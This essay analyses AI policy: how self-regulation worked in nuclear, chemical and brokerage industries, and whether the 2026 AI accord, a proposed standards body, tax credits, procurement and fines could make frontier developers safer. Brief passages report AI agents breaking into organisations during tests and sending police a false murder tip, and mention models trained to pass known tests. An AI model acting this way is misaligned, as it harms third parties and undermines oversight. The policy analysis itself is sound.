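People who study self-regulation often point to five conditions for success. The table compares the three schemes on each.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Stockbrokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong, since one accident could close every plant | Strong after Bhopal | Weaker, since customers can't easily do without the industry |
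| Few members | 45 operators in 1995 and 25 by 2012 | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies in the 1990s | More than 3,000 firms |
| Visible performance | Peers inspect and grade every plant | Companies assessed themselves until outside auditors arrived | FINRA examines firms and publishes disciplinary records |
| Expulsion that hurts | Yes, through insurance | No | Yes, because the firm loses its business with the public |
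| Credible government threat | The NRC can close a plant | No agency enforced the codes | The SEC can overrule or replace the regulator |

A shared reputation helps explain why companies set up these schemes. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers dangerous. But a shared reputation doesn't explain why some schemes work and others don't, because nuclear and chemical companies both had this reason to act and their schemes had different results. It also isn't essential, since the law can force firms to take part, as it does with stockbrokers.

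INPO's annual meeting was possible because INPO had few members. A chief executive is much easier to embarrass in front of a few dozen peers than in front of 3,000 strangers. FINRA can manage with a large membership only because it can fine or expel members instead of embarrassing them.

INPO's reviewers could see a great deal, and they became more candid when the public could see less. Secrecy worked there because the people who did see the grades could put pressure on a bad operator. Anybody could look up a chemical plant's emissions, but the industry's codes set no target to judge them against. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, perhaps because accidents were more visible. In Barnett and King's data, an average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its share price, and a death cost it another 2.6%. A slightly dirtier year would have attracted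 much less attention. This explanation is only a guess, though, because the estimates for accidents and pollution come from different statistical methods.

The threat of expulsion has to be believable as well as painful. The NASD could have ruined any dealer on Nasdaq, but it was reluctant to act against the firms that dominated it. INPO's structure suggests a similar weakness, since its board consists of industry chief executives. Its founders considered appointing outsiders but decided that plant owners would not accept such a board's authority.

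Government backing looks like the most important of the five conditions, since both schemes with real power over their members had it. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The SEC had the power to correct the NASD, but acted only after two academics had made the problem public.

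A government can also be unwilling to use its power. Before the financial crisis of 2008, Citigroup built up large hidden risks, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have objected but did not. Taylor and Wolak suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They have good evidence of this for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, which found jobs for politicians' friends and relatives and paid for favourable research. They say there is no comparable evidence for the large banks.

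We can't tell from these three cases how much each condition matters. INPO met all five, while Responsible Care clearly met only the first, so any of the other four could explain the difference. The best evidence also comes from the least successful scheme, because only the chemical industry had enough non-members for a proper comparison. If researchers could have studied INPO this way, they might have found that it achieved less than its admirers believe.

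The table also leaves out competition. For most of INPO's early history, regulators set the price of electricity and nuclear utilities hardly competed with one another, so they could share what they had learned without losing customers and had little to gain by taking risks. Reliable plants also made more money. On Taylor and Wolak's figures, a plant earned at least $35 after operating costs for each megawatt-hour it sold at average market prices. A 1,000-megawatt plant that ran for an extra tenth of the year would therefore have made about $31 million more.

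Taylor and Wolak worry that markets could make this incentive work against safety. In the summer of 2011, electricity in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the same plant would earn almost $3 million an hour, and its owner would have a strong reason to delay shutting it down for safety checks.

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and share a reputation. But they compete fiercely, and an inspector from a rival company could learn valuable secrets. They also have no regulator comparable to the NRC, with inspectors at every site and the power to shut down a dangerous project. Without one, an industry body for AI could easily end up more like Responsible Care than INPO.

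## Can the accord and the standards body of 2026 police frontier AI?

In September 2026, six leading American AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises about safety controls and audits. Three of them were also planning a standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. Both schemes depend on the developers' cooperation, because neither gives a government agency new power over a company that fails to comply.

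### What the companies signed

President Trump and six executives signed the accord on September 29. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and of AMD, another chipmaker, attended the meeting but did not sign.

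The accord is 308 words long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits". The accord had no deadlines at first. The dates in the table come from a White House statement of early December, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

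| Layer | What each company promises | What the accord leaves open | Date added in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking | How strict the controls must be | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release | December 31, 2026 |
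| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess the controls | Who qualifies, what the auditor tests and who sees the results | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed | What the directors must do about a serious problem | "Aim to" meet by January 31, 2027 |

The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency, no standards for auditors' independence and no duty to publish audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but a company could ignore it without breaking any law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies need not use the same testing method, so their audits would be hard to compare.

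The accord also limits the auditor to assessing whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. Auditors in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similarly limited task, and certification did not detectably reduce emissions.

### The first two months

In October, the Associated Press asked the signatories what they were doing. As KSL reported, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and Anthropic said it was bringing in independent evaluators. Meta had updated its standards for training and releasing its most capable models. Google referred to a post by Pichai about its testing, and Nvidia and xAI did not reply. The White House did not directly say how it would monitor the companies.

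Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chairman Andrew Ferguson. Its powers were unclear when it began, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026).

By the end of November, two companies that had signed the accord were asking for much more. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, describes a second essay by Amodei, published on November 30. He suggested that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators inside each company, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. On the same day, Brockman and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. Axios reported no new laws and no real enforcement in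 the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

Amodei also confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks. The accord did not require this. On Gan's figures, if a developer level with two rivals fell six weeks behind them, its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 31%. The sacrifice is real but small, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was for safety.

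On December 3, members of the Force met all six companies and set the dates in the table. Some companies may already have hired auditors, but the accord had been in place for two months before anyone set a date for doing so. The dates make the promises easier to check, because outsiders can find out whether a company has named an auditor by December 31 but cannot judge whether its controls are "robust".

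### The planned standards body

The standards body could fill some of the gaps in the accord. The idea began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had started before Amodei's first essay.

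*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the plan, based on later reporting by The Information that it describes as unverified. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which would define the word "independent" in the accord. The companies had tentatively chosen the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

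The three companies first wanted the body to have federal oversight. They dropped that plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The change removes the most important part of the FINRA model, the federal law and the agency behind it. Without such a law, a developer that disliked the standards could refuse to join, or leave. Stan reports that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

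Industry funding is less of a problem, since INPO (the nuclear industry's inspectorate) and FINRA also rely on it. But a government agency can step in if either body is too lenient with its members. The standards body would have nobody above it to correct it, and its three large founders would also supply much of its money. The auditors it certifies would need work from the same companies.

Only weak sources report that the body formally launched in October. The best-supported reports, from September, describe a planned body with no chief executive and no published rules, so it is too early to count it as a check on any developer.

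### Evaluators inside the companies

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to host could follow a training run while it happens, whereas an ordinary auditor might see only a finished model and the company's description of its safeguards. Earlier access matters because the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 took place during tests, before any audit of a finished product would have begun. According to PYMNTS, some of the organisations that the models attacked never noticed, so the public can't rely on victims to report such failures.

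In their October statements, the companies did not specify what the evaluators would see. To be useful, the evaluators would need records of what AI agents did during training and tests, access to models the company uses only internally, and permission to talk to staff in private. They would also need to know what they may tell people outside the company, and whether the company can end their contract for disclosing it.

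The last point worries critics such as Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, who told the Associated Press that a company can put undue pressure on evaluators it hires. A confidential evaluator can still be useful, as INPO's private reports showed, but INPO could count on other chief executives, insurers and a regulator to put pressure on a bad operator. An AI evaluator who reports only to the company has nobody else to turn to if the company ignores the report.

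### Can the FTC enforce a promise?

An author at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the accord has more force than it seems to. The companies made their promises in public, so the FTC could act against a company that breaks them. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and a false claim about safety can count as deception even if the company made it voluntarily.

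The FTC can enforce precise promises more easily than vague ones. It could show fairly easily that a company had claimed to have an external auditor when it had none. It would struggle to show that controls were not "robust", or that a company had not "aimed" to convene a committee. Enforcement also tends to be slow. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook accepted an order to change its practices. Facebook paid a penalty of $5 billion only in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order. By contrast, David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, says that the time between generations of AI models is now "measured in weeks".

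The FTC's power also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that signs nothing can't break the accord, and vague promises carry less risk of FTC action than specific ones.

The FTC is already investigating AI companies. KSL reports that the inquiry, which the agency announced after the White House meeting, covers dangers that technology from OpenAI, Anthropic and others may pose to consumers. This is a wider subject than broken promises. The inquiry was under way before the accord, so the accord can't have prompted it. Its outcome may depend partly on politics, since Ferguson also sits on a group that Trump set up to keep the United States dominant in AI.

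The Cato Institute author worries instead that the government will do too much. The accord doesn't limit what officials may do to a company they consider in breach, or protect a company that passes its audit. An episode in October shows how vague the companies' duties are. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The White House replied that notifying the authorities and repairing the damage was "not optional", although the accord doesn't require companies to notify anyone.

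### Is a voluntary scheme better than waiting for a law?

Supporters of the accord can point out that the companies signed it 17 days after Amodei's first essay, while Congress has yet to pass a law. The companies also know far more about their models than any regulator does. A law that prescribed particular safeguards could soon be out of date, as The National Law Review notes, whereas a duty to show an expert that the safeguards work could last longer. The Cato Institute author adds that audits may find faults before they cause harm. If an accident happens anyway, the records could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or unlucky.

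These are good arguments for audits, but not for letting the company choose its own auditor. The government could appoint the auditor, or require the company to choose from a list, and leave the technical methods to experts. The Cato Institute author prefers to avoid government licensing because it can be slow and rigid, which is a real drawback. But a company that can choose any auditor can choose a lenient one, and because nobody has to publish the results, an auditor who misses a serious problem may keep their reputation.

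Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that smaller developers were unhappy about the White House's talks with the largest companies about frontier rules. The head of the Canadian developer Cohere accuses the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel". Even a voluntary standard could affect companies that had no part in writing it, because courts may come to treat it as the normal level of care.

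Making the rules compulsory would not remove this objection. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and companies with many small models can't. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would meet most of the objection, but it would leave out smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which some safety advocates consider dangerous.

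The most serious charge against the accord is that it makes a real law less likely because politicians can say they have dealt with the problem. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute and a former FTC adviser, says the accord is weaker than the promises companies made to the Biden administration, which included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Trump has also tried to block state laws on AI. But the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps", and Amodei has since asked Congress for binding rules. Nobody can know whether Congress would have acted without the accord, and Trump's opposition to regulation was an obstacle before the companies signed it.

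### Safer models in the same race

Gan argues that even if every signatory kept its promises and hired a strict auditor, the race would continue at the same speed or faster. The accord doesn't limit how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable, so each company gains as much as before from speeding up.

Audits could reduce the danger by pushing companies to do more safety work. To estimate how much this could achieve, Gan makes all three developers in the model raise the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 10% or 25%.

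| Share of compute for safety | Share that racing developers put into capability research | Risk of catastrophe when they race | Risk under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety work lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, which would be a major achievement for an audit. But developers respond by racing harder, as they do when safety research becomes more productive. They do this because once their models are safer, another month of delay reduces the risk by less, while the reward for arriving early stays the same.

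This response is probably stronger in the model than it would be in practice. The modeled developers spend 25% of their compute on safety and 75% on research, which leaves none for serving customers. Real companies need revenue from customers, so they would offset less of the gain in safety.

Gan's calculation also doesn't measure how well audits work. It sets a level of safety work that the accord doesn't require, and the accord could achieve much less. The accord could also slow developers down, which the model leaves out, if a board committee halted training until engineers had fixed a fault found in an audit. The accord allows a committee to do this but doesn't require it, and a company that stopped alone would lose ground to rivals that carried on.

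Amodei's second essay suggests limiting speed by having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That could be a substantial delay if new generations are only weeks apart, though companies could presumably keep using older models for research. The wait would also have to bind every developer, or those that ignored it would gain on the rest. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

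## Which rewards could make safety pay?

Congress has not passed the binding rules that Amodei asked for, but it could pay developers to do more for safety than they otherwise would. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks rewards have a better chance than rules while American politicians see AI as a race against China, because a tax credit or a government contract doesn't slow a company down. He also thinks rewards have little downside, but whether he is right depends on what the money buys and what companies would have done without it.

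### A tax credit for safety research

A tax credit lets a company subtract part of what it spends from its tax bill. With a 50% credit, each dollar of qualifying research costs the company 50 cents and taxpayers the other 50, so any project that returns the company more than 50 cents per dollar spent is worth doing. The safety measure in the earlier example costs 10 and is worth 4 to the developer that pays for it. With a 50% credit, that developer would still lose 1, and only a rate above 60% would change its decision.

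American companies get far less than that now. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit*, the existing credit has an average effective rate of 8.2%. The Service estimates that the best rate would be 14% if research is worth twice as much to society as to the company that does it, and 21% if it is worth four times as much. A much higher rate for safety research is at least defensible, because the measure in the example is worth more than ten times as much to society as to the developer.

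Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a special credit of this kind in *Racing to Safety* (2026). They say that for every dollar an AI company spends on safety, it spends tens or hundreds on capabilities. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, lists the spending that would qualify, including research on making models behave as intended, tests of how well they withstand attacks, methods for understanding their decisions, and staff training in secure design. The tax authorities would start with broad, verifiable categories and refine them as the field matures.

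That draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), would have companies document their safety work in detail. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would decide which work was genuine, using industry benchmarks and its experience with claims for ordinary research. A company whose system later failed badly would have to repay the benefit. Narotzki warns that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge such claims.

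The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a rival credit of 25% in its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more on safety research than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years.

Small details could undo the incentive. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's Haykel gives the example of a company that spends $40 million on qualifying research. The credit makes $10 million of its income tax-free, which saves it $2.1 million at the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, or about 5% of what it spent. A true 25% credit would save it the full $10 million. A company with no taxable profit would get nothing unless it could sell the credit or claim it in cash, which Haykel suggests allowing.

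The condition on spending creates two more problems. If the company spent $39 million last year, it earns a credit on the whole $40 million by spending $40 million this year, but nothing if it spends $39 million again. Each increase also makes the next year's target harder to reach. The government could avoid both problems by giving a credit only on spending above the level of a fixed base year.

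### When a third of the claim is capability research

Suppose a developer spends $60 million a year on safety research. The government introduces a 50% tax credit for this research, and the following year the developer claims the credit on $120 million of spending.

| | The whole claim is safety research | A third of it is capability research |
|---|---|---|
| Amount claimed | $120m | $120m |
| Real safety research | $120m | $80m |
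| Safety research the company would have done anyway | $60m | $60m |
| Extra safety research | $60m | $20m |
| Cost to taxpayers | $60m | $60m |
| Cost of each extra dollar of safety research | $1 | $3 |

If the company mislabels a third of the spending it claims as safety research, the credit produces two-thirds less extra safety research, because the $60 million that the company would have spent anyway stays the same and the whole loss falls on the extra research. A credit on only the increase in spending would cost taxpayers half as much, but mislabelling would still triple the cost of each extra dollar of safety research.

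If the company got its $20 million credit by relabelling research it was already doing, the money is a windfall. If the credit led the company to do more capability research, taxpayers have paid to speed up the AI race.

Arbel thinks companies are unlikely to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, since they already spend as much as they want on capabilities and would risk their reputations. But a company could simply relabel work it has already planned, and may do so in good faith. The technique that taught ChatGPT to follow instructions came out of safety research and also made ChatGPT a product that people wanted. One of the eight areas that qualify for the 25% credit is "human-AI collaboration", which could cover a lot of ordinary product design. Because tax returns are confidential, relabeling would put a company's reputation at risk only if the law also required the company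 to publish the work.

Existing tax rules suggest two ways to handle mixed projects. A project qualifies for the ordinary credit only if at least 80% of its research activities do. A similar threshold would disqualify a project that was one-third capability research, if an auditor could identify that share. The other approach comes from the rules for software that serves both a company's own staff and outsiders. According to Compute Law Blog, a company may sometimes count a flat 25% of the costs it can't separate. A flat share for research that advances both safety and capability would be crude, but the IRS wouldn't have to judge the purpose of every experiment.

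### What the orphan drug credit bought

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their proposal on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies had little reason to study diseases with few patients, so Congress offered them a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials and seven years of exclusive sales. A disease generally qualifies if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Companies had brought about ten drugs for such diseases to market in the decade before the law, and by 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved about 450.

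Kaiser Health News found in 2017 that about a third of those approvals had gone either to drugs that companies already sold for common conditions or to drugs that won several orphan approvals. More than 70 of the drugs, including the cholesterol drug Crestor, had started out in the mass market. This shows how companies can collect a reward for work that costs them much less than inventing a new drug. Not all of this is abuse, because an old drug may help people with a rare disease.

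Nobody can attribute all 450 drugs to the tax credit, because exclusive sales and high prices were also strong incentives, and genetics made rare diseases easier to study. Congress cut the credit in 2017, and it now covers 25% of qualifying trial costs, according to the accounting firm Withum. Companies have kept developing orphan drugs since the cut, although they had begun many of the trials before it.

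A safety credit would also lack two things that helped the orphan drug credit. A drug company has to convince the FDA that its drug works before selling it, so patients get some assurance that the research achieved something. The company can then charge for the drug. No agency certifies that a method makes AI safe, and a developer that publishes the method can't charge rivals for using it.

Taxpayers could therefore pay for a lot of research that does little to improve safety. *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?*, an evidence review from the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, finds that tax breaks for research raise spending but seem to affect innovation much less.

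### The government as a customer

A government can also buy only from developers whose systems pass safety tests. The developers' reward is the profit on the contract, but the government has fewer suppliers to choose from and taxpayers may pay a higher price. Arbel would give careful developers priority for contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data.

Such tests would have to cover the models that a company sells to everyone. Otherwise the company could build a safer version for the government and change nothing else. The tests would also have to change often, because a developer can train a model to pass tests the developer has already seen.

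President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 could become a basis for this kind of purchasing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order invites developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners". The review is voluntary, but TechTarget questions whether companies that bid for federal contracts will be free to decline it in practice. The Federation of American Scientists objects that "trusted partner" has no established criteria, and that the same authority sets the standards and checks whether a model meets them. If contracts came to depend on trusted-partner status, officials could reward whichever companies they liked.

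The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows how a government can use its purchasing power against the limits a developer sets on its model's use. In early 2026, the department insisted on using Claude, Anthropic's model, for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department could have bought from another company, but it instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. This put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million and Anthropic's business with other military contractors.

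The department based the designation on two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August, a judge in California ruled that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear Claude would refuse to work in an operation. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court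 probably would.

An army has good reasons not to depend on software that might refuse an order, but it can protect itself by choosing another supplier, without barring its contractors from using the software. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

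Anthropic did not give in, and it survived. It says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, but *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A $200 million contract is a small reward for a company of that size, and exclusion from the whole defence industry is a much larger threat. I think a law that reserved contracts for tested systems should therefore also forbid officials from blacklisting a developer for setting stricter limits.

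Arbel would reward private customers too, with a tax credit of perhaps 10% for buying certified AI services. He points out that foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits, and expects foreign AI developers to respond similarly. The credit would cost taxpayers $1 billion for every $10 billion of certified sales. If the certificate were easy to get, it would mostly subsidise the use of AI, which would make winning the race more valuable.

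### Paying only for results

A company gets a tax credit even if its research fails. A government can instead promise a prize or a large order to whoever succeeds.

The American government did both in Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme of 2020. It paid Moderna to develop and test a vaccine and also ordered 100 million doses. Pfizer took no federal research money, but the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, to be paid only if regulators authorised the vaccine. American regulators authorised both vaccines that December, but they never authorised two of the other four that the programme backed. Taxpayers bore much of the cost of those failures, whereas Pfizer would have borne the cost itself if its vaccine had failed.

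A commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine, which protects children against pneumonia and meningitis, rewarded manufacturers only through orders. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to raise the price of early doses for poor countries to $7. In return, manufacturers agreed to sell later doses for no more than $3.50. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that coverage in these countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

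The comparison covers only two vaccines. The first two manufacturers had also nearly finished developing their vaccines before the commitment took effect, so the case is better evidence that a guaranteed order can speed up production than that it can lead to an invention.

In both programmes, the buyers could describe what they wanted and use clinical trials to check whether they got it. Nobody can yet write an equally clear specification for a safe AI model. Governments could write one for something narrower, such as a tool that detects faults deliberately planted in a model and whose error rate stays below a stated limit. A prize suits this problem because society needs only one good method, and the government can require the winner to publish it. Judges would have to keep their test cases secret, or competitors would build tools that worked only on those cases.

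Prizes can also be small. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the US government pay people who find safety faults in AI models, as software companies already do for security faults. The government would pay only when someone finds a fault, and outsiders with no stake in the developer could take part.

Arbel also suggests letting developers patent safety methods, provided they license them to everyone at modest rates. In the earlier example, developer A could charge B and C 3.5 each for a measure that is worth 4 to each of them. A would collect 7, gain 4 from using the measure itself, and come out 1 ahead after paying the 10 it cost. Taxpayers would pay nothing. But A can't collect more than the measure is worth to its rivals, so royalties, like an industry agreement, fail if the measure costs more than 12. A careless rival could also refuse to pay and go without the method,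 even though its models may need it most.

### Computing power and data

A developer that receives free computing power for safety research can move its own chips to capability research. Even if every donated chip runs safety experiments, the reward then works like cash the developer can spend as it likes. Donated chips therefore may not relieve a shortage like the one at OpenAI, whose safety team reportedly had trouble getting enough computing power from the company.

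Subsidising a safety-conscious developer can also make the industry less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. It defines a developer as safety-conscious if it believes safety is harder to achieve than its competitors believe it is. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors typically improves overall safety, but subsidising one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often reduces it. This is likely because the subsidy also makes the developer more competitive, and its competitors respond by taking less care over safety. A government would therefore need to know how much more safety-conscious its favoured developer was, and a developer that wanted the subsidy would have an incentive to exaggerate the difference.

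Public computing power is probably more useful to universities and nonprofits, which are not trying to build the most capable model. It would then support safety research directly, but it would give frontier developers no reason to be more careful. Government data is easier to target at developers. For example, classified knowledge about weapons could help them test whether a model reveals dangerous information, and it should do little to make the model more capable.

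### Medals and flags

Honours cost very little, and Arbel cites two American programmes as evidence that they work. The Baldrige Award, which Congress created in 1987 to improve the quality of American goods and services, carries no cash prize. The government agency that runs it commissioned a study that estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration gives a flag to workplaces that join its Voluntary Protection Programs, and these workplaces have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages.

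Selection effects bias both figures. The Baldrige estimate, from 2011, rests on a survey of organisations that had applied for the award. Organisations apply if they expect to benefit, and those that did benefit are more likely to answer a survey about it. Many would have improved without the award. The programme may still be good value, because even if only a hundredth of the estimated benefit were real, the ratio of benefits to costs would be about 8 to 1. But the ratio is high partly because the programme is cheap, and it doesn't measure how much a typical applicant changed.

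The injury figure is weaker evidence. A workplace generally needs a below-average injury rate to join OSHA's programme, so members would look safer even if joining changed nothing. Members are also exempt from routine inspections, so the flag isn't the only reward. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that OSHA had not developed goals or measures for assessing the programme's performance. A fair test would compare new members' injury rates over time with those of similar workplaces that did not join.

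For AI, Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, and a public ranking of those that solve recognised safety problems first. There are so few frontier developers that most could win a medal every year or two unless the judges also considered universities and nonprofits. Arbel argues that companies can't easily fake the achievements behind a high ranking, but he notes that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general capability. A ranking based on those tests would reward the most capable models and give developers another reason to race.

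### Can a reward compete with the prize for being first?

Arbel argues that a subsidy for safety research can change what frontier developers do, even though it may look like a gift to rich companies that can already afford more of it. Drug companies were rich too, he says, and the orphan drug credit worked by changing where they spent their next dollar. I think he is right that rich companies still respond to prices. OpenAI, for example, wants the ordinary research credit to cover more of its computing costs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*. Widening that credit would also make capability research cheaper, which would reduce the advantage of a special credit for safety.

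A bigger difficulty is that safety research may slow a developer down as well as cost it money. Gan estimates that a developer that falls a month behind two evenly matched rivals loses 2.5% of its expected value. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $25 billion a month, or about $800 million a day. Gan fitted these figures to an assumed race, and they may be far too high. But even if the true loss were a tenth as large, the $60 million credit in the table would not cover a day's delay.

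A credit can pay for safety research while developers race, but no realistic credit will make a leading developer slow down. Developers may even speed up as their AI systems become safer, as they do in Gan's model.

Arbel's best argument for rewards is that they could prepare the way for stricter rules. Legislators can't require a safety method that nobody has invented, and today's tests are too poor to support a demanding standard. Subsidised research could produce better methods and tests, and courts could then treat their use as part of the reasonable care that every developer owes. This possibility is a good reason to pay for safety research even if no developer slows down, as long as developers have to publish what they learn.

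## How large must a penalty be to change what a developer does?

A developer can't turn down a fine the way it can turn down a tax credit or a prize. In the earlier example, a penalty of more than 6 was enough to make developer A pay for a safety measure it would otherwise have skipped, but that assumed A was certain to be penalized. Real companies sometimes break rules without anyone noticing, so a real penalty has to be larger.

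### The chance of getting caught

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people deciding whether to break a law weigh what they would gain against the punishment and the chance of receiving it. For a company that cares only about money, a fine deters if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the company will have to pay, F is the fine and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose a developer can gain $500 million by skipping a safeguard, perhaps because its model then reaches customers sooner. If the authorities catch and fine one breach in five, the fine must exceed $2.5 billion. If they catch one in two, it must exceed $1 billion.

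A smaller fine is enough if the regulator can also take back the gain, because a company that gets caught then loses the $500 million as well.

| Share of breaches that end in a fine | Fine needed if the company keeps its gain | Fine needed if the regulator takes back the gain |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | $1bn | $500m |
| One in five | $2.5bn | $2bn |
| One in ten | $5bn | $4.5bn |

The middle column is probably more realistic, because a regulator can recover the profit from an early release but can't easily take back a lead in the AI race.

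Mistakes by the regulator also raise the required fine. If it fines 20% of the companies that break the rule and 5% of those that keep it, breaking the rule raises a company's chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed $3.3 billion. A very large fine combined with frequent mistakes would also drive honest companies out of the market.

The $500 million is only an illustration, and the gain could be much larger. Gan estimates that each day of delay costs a developer worth $1 trillion about $800 million, so skipping a safeguard that takes a week would gain it nearly $6 billion. If only one breach in five is fined, the fine would have to be nearly $30 billion to cancel that gain. Even if delay costs a tenth of Gan's estimate, the fine would have to be almost $3 billion.

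### What the laws punish

The European Union's AI Act sets much larger fines than any American state law. A company that provides a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. That fine would deter a breach worth $500 million to the developer only if the authorities caught at least 42% of such breaches.

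The EU reserves its highest fines for practices it bans outright. Since December 2, 2026, these practices have included AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine for a company is 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the same $40 billion in turnover, that is $2.8 billion, which would be enough even if the chance of being fined were one in five.

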